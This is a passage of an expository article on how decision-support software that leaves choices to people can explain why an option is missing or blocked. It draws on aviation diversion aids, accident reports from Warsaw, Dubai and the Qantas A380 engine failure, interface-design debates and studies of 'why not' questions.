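# Explaining why an option is unavailable in decision aids that leave the choice to a person

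## How a decision aid rules options out

A decision aid is software that proposes, ranks or checks actions but leaves the decision to a person. The operator is the person who uses the aid and is responsible for the action taken, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a production planner or a doctor entering a prescription. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses military uses, dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. It also describes how they came to generate, evaluate and rank alternative courses of action. Many newer systems learn from data instead of relying on such trees.

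Software that ranks actions also leaves some out. An excluded option is an action that the operator might expect but that the system does not offer or will not carry out. For example, a pilot flying over Germany who has landed at a nearby airport twenty times will wonder why it is missing from the screen. Sydney is not an excluded option, because the pilot would not expect to see it.

In an invented case, a passenger jet is an hour from its destination when the airport there closes. The crew opens a diversion aid, a program that suggests other places to land. Its database holds six airports: Ashby, Brill, Corran, Dunmore, Elsted and Farrow. The screen lists Ashby, Brill and Corran, in that order. The captain knows Dunmore well and expected to see it, but nothing on the screen explains why it is missing.

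### Grounds for exclusion

Quite different facts could lie behind the missing airport.

| Ground | What might be true | What could bring the option back |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | The fuel on board runs out 30 miles short of Dunmore | Nothing the crew can do |
| In conflict with another commitment | Another flight has the only parking stand at Dunmore big enough for this jet | Moving the other flight |
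| Against a rule | Dunmore has a night curfew | A dispensation, or an emergency that overrides the curfew |
| Outside the user's authority | The airline lets only its operations centre choose Dunmore | A call to the operations centre |
| Predicted unsafe | The forecast crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit | A newer forecast, or a later arrival |
| Removed by an early filter | The aid loads only airports within 200 miles, and Dunmore is 210 miles away | A wider filter |
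| Resting on missing data | Dunmore's last weather report is hours old, so the aid cannot assess it | A radio call for the current weather |
| Never considered | A seventh airport, Garrick, would do, but nobody entered it in the database | The captain's own memory |

Ruled-out options all look alike on the screen, whatever the reason. One radio call may resolve the problem if the reason is an old weather report, but the same call wastes time if the reason is fuel.

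The last ground, and the hardest to notice, is that an option was never given to the decision aid. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) tested a planner that picks a landing site for a light aircraft with a dead engine near Washington, D.C. Its options included six airports but not Dulles International. The omission affected their results, which show a lopsided pattern of solutions that they attribute to the lack of airports in the northwest of the map. A pilot who asked "why not Dulles?" could not get an answer from the planner's calculations, because they never included Dulles.

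Waiting is another option that decision aids tend to leave out this way. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (2025) observes that research on visualization seldom counts "do nothing" as a possible action, although it can be wise when the decision-maker has little information or when acting too early would have bad consequences. The jet's crew could circle for a while in case the destination reopens, but an aid that lists only airports would not show that option.

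### Infeasible or outranked

There may also be nothing wrong with Dunmore at all. Perhaps the aid scored it fourth and the screen has room for three. Dunmore is then an outranked option: feasible, but left out because the system scored something else higher. An infeasible option is one that no solution can include under the constraints as they stand. A thought experiment separates the two. Delete Ashby, Brill and Corran from the database. An outranked Dunmore moves to the top of the list, and an infeasible Dunmore stays off it. (Some exclusions are neither. When a filter or a missing weather report removes an airport, nobody has yet worked out whether it would do.)

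A captain who thinks Dunmore is infeasible when it is only ranked lower gives up a usable airport, perhaps over a difference in score smaller than the error in the weather forecast. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If Dunmore is out of range but the captain thinks the aid only ranked it below Ashby, the captain may overrule the aid and head for an airport that the fuel will not reach, or may waste minutes adjusting preferences that cannot change the answer.

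Pilots do adjust preferences in this way. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built four versions of a diversion aid and tested them with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Two versions recommended up to three airports and let pilots edit the criteria. Some pilots, surprised that the airport they favoured was not recommended, removed or relaxed criteria until it appeared. They then took its appearance as confirmation, although it appeared partly because of their own edits. Changing criteria this way is reasonable when an airport has only been outranked, but it would be a bad way to treat a fuel limit.

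One of their scenarios shows how a small difference in score can remove a good option. Hamburg had closed, and the aid ranked Hanover first and left Berlin out of its recommendations because of slightly worse weather. The aid had no data on traffic, and in the real event behind the scenario, diverted flights had filled Hanover. Of the eight pilots who had no AI support, seven chose Berlin and one chose Hanover. Of the eight who had recommendations alone, six chose Hanover and none chose Berlin, even though the researchers had told them that the aid ignored anything not shown in its table. The groups are small, and the design cannot separate the effect of ranking Hanover first from the effect of leaving Berlin out. Still, a pilot might have reconsidered Berlin after reading "left out: slightly worse weather".

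Some designs blur the distinction between ruling an action out and ranking it below another. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) gives a sample prompt for a language model that advises on trading, traffic control or power grids, and the prompt includes the step "reject unsafe or dominated actions". A dominated action is one that another action matches or beats on every count, so it is outranked. An operator who knew only that the model had rejected an action at this step would not know whether the action was dangerous or just outranked. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) goes further by using a ranking to prohibit actions. An AI model assigns a value to each possible action, and the person may choose only from a set that the system builds from those values. One setting controls how many actions remain, from all of them to only the top-ranked one.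 The system removes actions that the person could otherwise take because the model gave them lower values.

Underneath lies a choice that the designer makes for each condition. A hard constraint is a condition that the system will not let any solution break. A soft constraint is a preference that a solution may break at a cost. Hard constraints make options infeasible, and soft ones only push them down the list. Tekaslan and Atkins treat nearly everything about an airport as soft. Their planner scores each site as

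U = 0.5 × reachability + 0.1 × headwind + 0.05 × runway size + 0.15 × (no commercial traffic) + 0.15 × (not a military field),

where the last two terms are either 0 or 1. A commercial airport therefore forfeits 0.15, and it can win that back with a reachability term 0.3 higher than its rival's. Reagan National, which is commercial but central, drew 278 of 1,000 simulated landings. College Park, neither commercial nor military, drew 314. The planner puts a finite price even on flying through prohibited zones.

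Coding the same facts as hard constraints would have changed the answers. Two of the six fields are military, and Tekaslan and Atkins note that US regulations permit emergency landings there without prior authorization. A flat ban on military fields would be correct on most days but would wrongly exclude them in an emergency. A hard constraint requiring the airline's own ground staff could also exclude usable airports. *Anatomy of a Crash* (2014) traces where flights went after an Asiana jet crashed at San Francisco in July 2013. Some landed at airports where their airline did not operate, which inconvenienced passengers, but the constraint would have ruled those landings out.

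The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the software should judge. One wanted it to keep to hard facts such as wind and fuel and leave company preferences to the crew. Another wanted it to judge when a situation is bad enough that landing somewhere is acceptable "even if I am now busting a limit."

### Where in the software it happens

The stage at which the software drops an option largely determines whether anyone can later find out why. Suppose the diversion aid loads candidate airports, tests them against hard constraints, searches for a route to each, and then scores the results.

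Filtering at the loading stage leaves the least record of why an option was excluded. If the aid loads only airports within 200 miles, Dunmore, at 210 miles, never reaches the later stages and does not appear in any log. The reason is recorded only in the filter's condition. An engineer can recover the reason by rerunning the query without the distance limit, but since the aircraft has moved, this requires knowing its position at the time of the original query.

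A program that uses hard constraints can keep a better record of why it ruled an option out. When Dunmore fails the fuel test, the program can store which test it failed and by how many miles. But a program that stops at the first failed test to save time stores only one reason when there may be several, so the crew might obtain a dispensation from the curfew and only then discover the crosswind. Sometimes the reason is a combination of constraints that cannot all hold (in its smallest form, a minimal infeasible subset). For example, at full speed the jet reaches Dunmore before the curfew but uses some of its fuel reserve, while at an economical speed it keeps the reserve but arrives too late. In a telecommunications example from *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a solver that fails to find a new route through a network could explain the failure by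 naming the constraints that clash and suggesting which one to relax, such as the limit on the number of hops.

The search may also run out of time. Finding a glide path that avoids traffic takes a lot of computing, so Tekaslan and Atkins cap the number of positions their planner may examine. Their limit for real-time use is three seconds, about the time a Cessna 182 needs to settle after an engine failure. In one set of trials, the planner found a path to the best-scoring site in 760 of the 975 cases they analysed. In the other 215, it reached the cap and fell back on another runway or airport, though with a higher cap it would eventually have found a path to the best site. If a pilot asked why that site was missing, the accurate answer would be that the search stopped early, not that the site was unreachable.

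Scoring gives a number to every option that reaches that stage, and the record lasts as long as the software keeps the scores of options ranked below third. It is less clear whether a score explains why an option was ruled out. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted sum that penalised failing a criterion more heavily than it rewarded exceeding one. They concede that with so many criteria, it was as hard to tell what had kept an airport off the list as it would be with a neural network. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares neural networks with more readable systems that choose an emergency airport through explicit IF–THEN rules, using 7,140 labelled scenarios generated by expanding professional pilots' survey answers. A developer can inspect these rules to see how the inputs led to the choice.

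A record in the engine is of little use to the operator unless the screen shows it. In a design pattern for explaining a single AI decision, Microsoft warns that an explanation may be impossible because the AI system passes nothing useful to the interface. It advises designers in that position to press their own team for a way to explain the decision.

### What the operator sees

When the software excludes Dunmore, the screen can hide the airport, show it in gray so that the captain cannot select it, show it in gray with a reason, or let the captain select it after a warning. Designers have argued about these choices for ordinary menu items since the 1980s, and much of the published advice comes from that debate.

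In *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, a collection for the US Air Force, Smith and Mosier (1986) told designers to display only the options currently available to the user. They reasoned that a user who picks a displayed option and then learns that it is unavailable finds the system unpredictable and becomes confused and irritated. Hiding also saves time. In an experiment by Francik and Kane (1987), in *Optimizing Visual Search and Cursor Movement in Pull-Down Menus*, people selected items faster when the menu dropped inactive entries than when it grayed them out. That result does not show how people interpret the missing entries. Nielsen, in *Inactive GUI Controls*, recalls that early versions of Microsoft Office hid seldom-used menu items, and that many users concluded that the functions did not exist. Hiding makes most sense for things that the user can never have or need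 not know about. HashiCorp's *Show, hide, and disable* tells designers to hide actions for which the user lacks permission. Hiding makes less sense for an option that the user already knows exists.

Gruber (2008) defends graying an item out because the screen then shows the true state of affairs, and Nielsen adds that each item stays where users have learned to find it. But a gray item can also suggest something the designer may not intend. Raymond Chen (2004), in *When do you disable an option and when do you remove it?*, reports, without naming the experiments, that users who see a disabled option expect to be able to enable it if they tinker enough. Chen's rule is to gray out an option if the user can do something to enable it, and otherwise to remove it. This works for a colour setting on a black-and-white printer, but in the diversion aid it would remove Dunmore when there is not enough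 fuel to reach it, and the captain would have to guess again.

Adding a reason answers most of these complaints. *Disabling Inactive Menu Items* (ignore the code, 2008) credits the idea to Apple, which in 1991 encouraged developers to write pop-up help that explained an item's current state. Nielsen also recommends giving a reason, after using two AI research tools to go through about 60 sources. Most of those sources favoured disabled items with an explanation, but Nielsen found no credible user data behind any of the positions, so the agreement is mainly a matter of opinion. HashiCorp advises against disabled elements because people who rely on assistive technology cannot navigate to them. Those people would also miss a reason that appears only when someone points at a gray item. Putting the reason in plain text next to "Dunmore" avoids this problem.

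The remaining choice is to leave the option selectable. In *Don't hide or disable menu items* (Joel on Software, 2008), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued for keeping the item active and, if the action cannot go ahead, displaying a message that tells the user why. This is still a refusal, but it gives the reason only after the click. A true warning lets the operator proceed, unlike the hard stops in some hospital ordering systems. Warnings suit cases where the operator may know more than the software, such as when a weather report is old, a forecast is cautious or an emergency overrides a rule, but they don't help when an option is physically impossible, such as when a jet lacks the fuel for it.

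Warnings also influence people who disagree with them. In the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots could choose any airport in the table, and some pilots saw red marks showing which criteria each airport failed. Several airports had red marks for slightly wet runways. Pilots without the marks dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the marks found them hard to ignore although they judged the runways safe, and one said that this was why Hanover had started to look attractive.

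## Accidents and field reports: actions refused without a stated reason

A captain who knows why the diversion aid left out Dunmore can check whether the exclusion is based on wrong data, try to remove its cause, choose another airport, or judge whether to override the aid. The captain later has to explain the choice to the airline or an investigator, and Dunmore's absence from the screen is a poor explanation.

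Accident reports are useful for testing these arguments because investigators reconstruct what a crew did and believed, sometimes to the second. A report can establish that operators needed a reason and did not have one, but not how often this happens, since nobody investigates the flights on which a blocked command did no harm. Investigators also cannot rerun an accident with a message on the screen to see whether it ends differently. Calculation can sometimes narrow the possibilities, and there are enough figures from a 1993 landing at Warsaw to attempt this.

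### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the logic that held back the aircraft's stopping systems.

A jet slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are wing panels that rise to cut lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. On the A320, an interlock (logic that blocks a command until specified conditions are met) kept the spoilers and reversers shut until the aircraft was on the ground, because opening them in flight could cause a crash. The brakes had a separate condition.

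| Device | What had to be true before it would work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

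Several things together kept these conditions from being met. Other crews had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind reported by the control tower would have given them a slight headwind, but a storm front was crossing the airfield, and by touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot flying banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. At that speed the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight, and the runway was covered in water.

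| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Event | Distance from start of runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main wheels touch | 770 m |
| 3 | Nose wheels touch | 1,028 m |
| 4 | Reverser levers at full | 1,113 m |
| 9 | Left main wheels touch, and the interlock releases the spoilers and reversers | 1,525 m |
| 11 | Spoilers fully open | 1,680 m |
| 13 | Wheel brakes begin to work | 1,830 m |
| 14 | Reversers at full available power | 1,900 m |
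| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |
| 34 | Aircraft hits the embankment | 2,890 m |

The pilot flying tried the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down, and when the brakes didn't work, asked the other pilot to help. The commission concluded that the bounce of the right wheels had given both pilots the false impression that both main legs were on the runway. It therefore seemed to them that the brakes had failed.

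The crew had better information about the wind. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the commission criticised them for not reacting to it. The commission made no finding on whether they knew the interlock's conditions. Documentation did exist, and *Selected Appendices from the Airbus A320-211 Warsaw Accident Report* (Gröning, 1997) reproduces pages on the spoilers, reversers and brakes.

### Could a message have helped?

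If the cockpit screen at Warsaw had shown "left main gear not compressed" when the pilots pulled the reverser levers, the message would have been useful because the sensors were right and the pilots were mistaken. The usual argument for checking the data behind a block assumes instead that the data may be wrong. But the pilots would have had only five seconds to use the message before the left wheels came down anyway.

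The pilots could have put the left wheels down sooner, but Leyman (1996) estimated that braking would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, modelled the landing in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* from the official figures and some estimates. Compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes. When the nose wheels touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still holding up 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft weighing about 59, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The load came close to the required amount at about 143 knots.

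The flight recorder shows the airspeed reaching 143 knots about six seconds after the first touch. So pilots who obeyed the message at once could have released the spoilers and reversers at best three seconds early. The aircraft was covering about 80 metres a second. It was already losing about 1 metre per second of speed every second, and the average during the braked part of the landing was 2.1. A rough estimate of the distance saved is

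3 s × 80 m/s × (1 − 1.0/2.1) ≈ 125 m.

The bracket is there because an aircraft that starts braking earlier also starts from a higher speed. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 220 more metres to stop short of the embankment. On these figures, it would still have hit the embankment, but more slowly.

The other option was to take off again. The commission held that this was justified and still feasible, and it faulted the crew for trying to brake instead. A message that the brakes were still locked out might have helped more here, because it would have given the pilots a reason to stop waiting for them. But they would have had to read it, believe it over their own impression that they had landed, and reverse their decision within a few seconds, with the reverser levers already pulled. We can't tell from the record whether they would have managed it.

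Knowing about the logic before the approach looks more valuable. A crew that understood that high speed and a one-sided touchdown could keep the spoilers and reversers from deploying could have flown a slower approach, used less flap or put both legs down firmly. A display that showed the limit during the approach might have done the same. In Leyman's model, the aircraft would have stopped 2,700 metres along the 2,800-metre runway if only its airspeed had been cut to 20 knots above the reference speed, and at 2,745 metres if only the braking delay had been removed. Both margins are small for a model that relies on estimates, but they suggest that what the crew knew five minutes earlier mattered about as much as anything the interlock did.

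The Warsaw crew also had no override, so the argument that operators need reasons to judge whether to override a block doesn't fully apply to their case. The commission recommended that Airbus study a way to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the interlock's conditions are not met. It did not recommend displaying the unmet condition. The two would probably work best together, because a crew with an override but no stated reason for the block might have to guess whether to use it, and a wrong guess could open the spoilers in the air.

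The pilots felt the right wheels and the nose wheels on the runway. If the screen had shown the reason, they could have compared it with what they felt before deciding.

Sources disagree about how much the interlock contributed to the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that design features had limited their use of the brakes. In a later analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified fundamental causal factors that the official report mentions but does not list as causes. Leyman thought it was not useful to isolate any single cause. Leyman also heard informally that Lufthansa had recommended using less flap in extreme weather as a temporary fix, and that Airbus had later changed the logic to shed some lift immediately on touchdown.

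### A switch that did nothing

At Warsaw the pilots believed they were on the ground while the interlock treated the aircraft as airborne. The reverse happened at Dubai on 3 August 2016, when the pilots of an Emirates Boeing 777 believed they were still airborne after the aircraft had touched down. It had floated a long way down the runway, so the captain decided to climb away and try the landing again, and pressed a switch that normally makes the autothrottle advance the engines to high power. But the right wheels had touched the runway about three seconds earlier, and the aircraft's logic disables that switch after touchdown, so the engines stayed at idle.

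The Air Accident Investigation Sector's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020) found that neither pilot knew the aircraft had touched down. The aircraft rose to 85 feet on its remaining speed, then sank and hit the runway 18 seconds after the captain began the go-around. All 300 people on board survived, but an explosion during the fire that followed killed a firefighter.

Either pilot could have pushed the thrust levers forward by hand at any point. The manufacturer calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the runway by at least 17 feet even if a pilot had done this as late as when the crew raised the landing gear, about eight seconds after pressing the switch. Dubai is therefore a stronger case for a message than Warsaw, because the crew had more time and a simple remedy that they already knew how to use.

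It is less clear that the message needed to give a reason. The pilots first had to notice that the command had failed. A small field on their displays still showed "IDLE", and neither looked at it. They would have known what to do sooner from the message "Engines at idle" than from an explanation of the switch's logic. The investigators recommended a similar alert for when a crew commands a go-around and the thrust is too low for it. They also accepted Boeing's argument that any alert close to touchdown distracts the crew and may lead to errors. That objection is weaker a few seconds later, when the aircraft is climbing with its engines at idle.

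The reason for the block would have been more useful in training. Aerossurance's *Emirates B777 A6-EMW*, a summary of the accident report, notes that the manuals did not explain why the autothrottle would not change mode when the logic disabled the switch. Emirates pilots practised abandoned landings in the simulator, but always with the aircraft still in the air. In one exercise they had to advance the levers by hand, but SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, points out that the autothrottle was off and the instructors had told them what to expect. On a normal flight the autothrottle was on, and pilots were used to pressing the switch.

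Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, used the term "automation surprises" for moments like this, when the automation does something the pilot did not expect or fails to do something the pilot did expect. In research during the 1990s, they traced these surprises to gaps in pilots' understanding of how the automation behaves in particular situations, combined with weak feedback about what it is doing. In 1997 they published a study of surprises that pilots of the A320, the type in the Warsaw accident, had experienced. Gaps in understanding and weak feedback both fit Dubai, but they need different remedies, because better feedback has to reach the pilot within seconds, while instructors can explain the logic in a classroom months earlier.

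### An hour to find another way

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after it left Singapore. Debris cut roughly 650 wires and damaged the brakes, the spoilers and much else. The aircraft could still fly and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled while they spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures on their screens. Then they tried to calculate whether they could stop on the runway at Singapore.

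The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports that the pilots at first had difficulty getting a landing distance because so many systems had failed. According to the Financial Mirror, the computers could not handle all the faults, so the pilots removed some of the inputs, and the computer then predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. It landed safely and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

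A missing result in a program like this can mean that the runway is too short, or that the program cannot do the calculation. If the runway is too short, the crew should find a longer one or make the aircraft lighter. If the program cannot do the calculation, they should simplify the inputs or work out the distance another way. Removing inputs until an answer appears makes sense only in the second case, and only if the crew removes the right ones. Some pilots in the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues did something similar, relaxing criteria until their favourite airport came up. If the Qantas pilots had removed a brake fault that lengthened the landing, the calculated distance would have been reassuring but too short. A message naming the inputs that prevented the calculation would have helped them choose which to remove.

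The program could also fail to give an answer when a landing was possible. The ATSB's *Landing distance calculation at aircraft weights below the A380 maximum landing weight* records that the program's method was too conservative, which could prevent a valid result when several systems had failed. The Qantas aircraft was about 41 tonnes above the maximum landing weight, so this finding does not by itself explain the crew's difficulty, but it shows why an operator might want to question a refusal. Airbus responded by changing the calculation, which is a better remedy than explaining a refusal that is wrong.

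This crew had time to use a stated reason, but they succeeded without one, so the case cannot show that a reason would have improved the outcome. At most, a reason might have saved them some time and kept them from having to gamble on which inputs to leave out.

### Preferences a planner could not meet

Complaints about missing reasons also come from people using software in calmer conditions. Military research laboratories in the US and allied countries developed Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles at once. The user calls a "play", such as sending vehicles to a location, and software agents plan how to carry it out. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), a book of requirements for designers, describes an evaluation of the prototype in July 2017.

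Evaluators praised a progress bar that showed what an agent was working on, such as "retrieving routes". But they found that the system did not explain why an agent could not meet the soft constraints users had chosen. Users also had to find out for themselves why the system had started a play on its own, since such plays "just appear" in the list.

A plan that misses a soft constraint can still go ahead, but the user needs to know why it missed to decide what to do next. Suppose the user prefers a vehicle to arrive within ten minutes, and the plan takes fourteen. If newly restricted airspace forced a detour, the user might ask whether the restriction can end early. If the nearest vehicle is busy with another play, the user might reassign it. If no vehicle is fast enough, the user can accept the delay and stop adjusting the settings.

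This evidence is thin. The evaluation was a trial run of a questionnaire, and the answers grew shorter and less useful as respondents worked through it. Some answers came from project team members describing what they had seen users do. McDermott and colleagues do not report how many people raised the problem or whether it led to a worse plan. Still, the evaluation shows that the need for an explanation arises in ordinary planning work, where a user would have time to read one and act on it.

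### Explaining a decision to someone else

The last argument for giving reasons is that some people must answer for decisions that software made. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service in which strangers share a van. Software matches the passengers and chooses the route and order of stops, and the driver carries out its decisions. The best route for the group may be poor for one passenger, who then asks the driver about the detour or late arrival.

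The drivers had little training in how the software made decisions and little access to the reasons for them, so they made up explanations on the spot. One told passengers that "the route changed because another passenger joined", and another said the route was the most efficient overall. Either could have been true on a given trip, but the driver often could not check. The researchers warn that such explanations may differ from the system's actual logic. Passengers cannot tell them from faithful explanations, in which every claim matches what determined the system's output.

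The drivers had reason to answer anyway, because passengers rated each ride and the ratings counted towards the drivers' evaluations. An unconvincing explanation could shift a passenger's distrust to the driver. One driver described apologising "like I'm the one who's late", and another admitted to speeding to make up for delays.

These drivers had less freedom to choose than a pilot or a planner. The interviews cover one service and rely on the drivers' own accounts. The researchers did not compare the improvised explanations with the software's records, so nobody knows how many were wrong. They also did not test whether passengers would have been happier with the real reason. An accurate explanation, such as "Your stop comes later because that saves the other passengers time", may still annoy a passenger.

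Missing reasons also caused trouble when drivers deviated from their instructions, as they sometimes did by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near a stop instead of at it. The company's logs could record the deviation without the driver's reason, so a driver who had tried to help a passenger could look like one who had ignored instructions.

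## What people ask about missing options, and what a full answer contains

The Shucle drivers invented explanations because the software gave them none. Designers who want to supply real ones need to know what people ask when an expected action is missing. Researchers have collected questions from people who watched automated plans, debugged their own programs or saw robots do housework. They did not observe pilots or doctors at work, so their collections are better evidence of which questions arise than of how often operators would ask them.

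### Questions about plans and programs

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of plans from planning software, which finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In one, a family of five crossed a river in a boat, with some restrictions on sailing it. In another, trucks and aircraft delivered six packages, and in the last, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants had no background in planning, but the researchers described each problem to them in detail. The participants rewatched each video and wrote down questions until they could not think of any more.

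| What the person asked | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why did the plan include this action? | 75 |
| Why did it include this action rather than a different one? | 35 |
| Why did it leave this action out? | 17 |
| Why did two actions come in this order? | 10 |
| Why did an action happen, or not happen, at a particular time? | 14 |
| "What" and "how" questions, and questions about something other than the plan | 17 |

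The researchers counted 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as contrastive "why" questions about the plan, meaning questions that ask why one thing happened rather than another. But most participants did not state the comparison. When someone asked why the plan included an action, the researchers supplied the words "rather than leaving it out". Only 35 questions named another action that the person had expected. The 89.9% therefore depends partly on a theory that "why" questions imply a comparison even when none is stated.

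The counts are more useful for showing how people ask about missing actions. In 17 questions, participants asked directly why the plan left an action out. In twice as many, they asked about the missing action by way of something that did happen. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Similarly, a captain who asks "Why Corran?" may want to know what is wrong with Dunmore, which a list of Corran's good points would not explain.

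For two of the videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which probably encouraged "why" questions. They gave no such instruction for the river crossing, yet 65 of the 67 questions about it were "why" questions. A bigger weakness is that all the questions came from 15 people, so a few talkative participants could have skewed the totals.

Programmers ask about missing events even more often. For *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2004) watched programmers build a Pac-Man game in Alice, a system for making interactive 3D worlds. Four of them worked with Alice alone, and 17 of their 25 questions were "why didn't" questions. Five others also had the Whyline, a prototype that lets a programmer choose a question about the program's behaviour from a menu and displays the events that answer it. Of their 24 questions, 19 were "why didn't" questions.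 The first of the five had an early version that could answer only "why did" questions, and he decided that "this thing is useless" when he found he couldn't ask why something hadn't happened.

The difference between the two studies may come from what people expected. The programmers had written code to make something happen, so they noticed when it did not. People watching somebody else's plan mostly notice what they are shown. A captain who has landed at Dunmore twenty times is probably more like the programmers.

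Ko and Myers also sorted the 36 "why didn't" questions by their answers. For 14, the answer lay in what the program did on that run. For example, one programmer expected Pac-Man to shrink on touching the ghost, but Pac-Man had just eaten the big dot, which turned the shrinking off. Another 10 asked about something that could never have happened, for instance because nothing in the program called the relevant code. The remaining 12 rested on a false assumption. A programmer might ask why a button did nothing when it had worked but had no visible effect.

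All of these have counterparts in the diversion aid. Dunmore may have failed a fuel test on this flight. Garrick can never appear, because nobody entered it in the database. The captain may also ask why Dunmore is missing when it is listed under an official code they did not recognise. An aid that always cites a constraint would give a wrong answer about Garrick and the overlooked code.

### When people ask something else

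In some settings, only a minority of questions are "why" questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched short videos of household robots and read reports of their work. Only 190 were "why" questions, and 28% of those named an alternative. People more often asked for details of what the robot had done, or whether it could do something else. When they rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question, "why" questions averaged 3.58 out of 5, the second lowest of 12 categories. Questions about how the robot would handle possible problems had the highest average, 4.01.

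Some of the gap between 10% here and over 90% in the planning study must come from the instructions. Wachowiak and colleagues asked what a robot should be able to answer, which invites people to list everything they might want to know. Their robots also mostly succeeded, so viewers had little to be surprised about. The people watching plans knew the goal and could see every step, so they had only the reasons left to ask about.

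Other research fits this reading. Krarup and colleagues cite a study in which users of an unfamiliar pilot simulation mostly asked for definitions. In another study they cite, people assessed a program playing StarCraft, a strategy game where much of the action is hidden, and over 70% of the questions were "what" questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, reports that Brian Lim and Anind Dey found "why not" questions were common for context-aware applications, which act on what they sense about a user's situation.

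People seem to ask "why not" once they know enough to expect an option and notice that it is missing. This fits experienced operators better than newcomers, who may first need to know what the symbols on the screen mean. The robot study offers limited support for this. Participants with more experience of robots asked fewer questions about simple facts and more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions, but there were only 24 of them.

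Participants in the robot study asked about more than causes. They also asked how the robot knew something, such as whether a dish was clean, and rated these questions as significantly more important than "why" questions. Another 86 questions were about how long something took or would take. A few were about the limits of the robot's abilities or who could give it orders. An operator facing a blocked option could reasonably ask all of these.

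### Why this rather than that

An event has many causes, and people usually want to hear about only one or two of them. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a fire. The oxygen and the spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it, because the room had just as much oxygen on the days when it did not burn.

Lipton turned this idea into a rule called the Difference Condition, which Miller (2018) quotes in *Contrastive Explanation*. In the rule, P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what the questioner expected (the foil). An explanation of why P happened rather than Q, called a contrastive explanation, must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to happen. In Miller's example, software labels a photograph as a crow and someone asks why it did not choose magpie. The answer should mention the magpie's white colouring rather than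 the beak and feathers, which helped to produce the label but are common to both birds.

The right answer therefore depends on the foil, which people often leave unsaid. In his review, Miller considers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" works if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action just as well.

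A captain who asks "Why isn't Dunmore there?" could have several foils in mind:

- Dunmore in Corran's place. The answer is whatever separates the two airports, such as Corran's longer runway.
- Dunmore somewhere on the list. The answer is whatever keeps it off, which may just be that the screen has room for three airports.
- Dunmore on the list, as it was last night. The answer is whatever has changed since then, such as the wind.

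The aid could ask the captain which one is meant, but that takes time. The Whyline avoided part of the problem by making programmers choose their question from a menu. The menu sometimes helped programmers before they had asked anything. One had confused two dots in the game, looked for questions about the dot she had in mind, found none, and realised that her code referred to the other. A diversion aid could let the captain type or tap any airport's name, and could then answer immediately and accurately, "Garrick is not in the database."

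Miller recounts that the philosopher Dennis Temple rejected the idea that the comparison matters, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about two facts. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would require fully explaining both why P happened and why Q did not, which is far more than the questioner wants.

Temple's version has some merit for operators. If Dunmore has a curfew and Corran does not, that difference is enough under Lipton's rule, and it might be enough for a curious passenger. But an operator who wants to make Dunmore available again needs to know every reason it is unavailable, including any crosswind.

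### Why an absence is harder to explain

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Lisbon to a small town in Norway with exactly one change. If the trip is possible, a single itinerary proves it. If it is impossible and there are 50 airports where the traveller might change planes, then all 50 itineraries must fail. The first flight may be missing for some, and the second for others.

The same asymmetry holds for any option that a system could reach in several ways:

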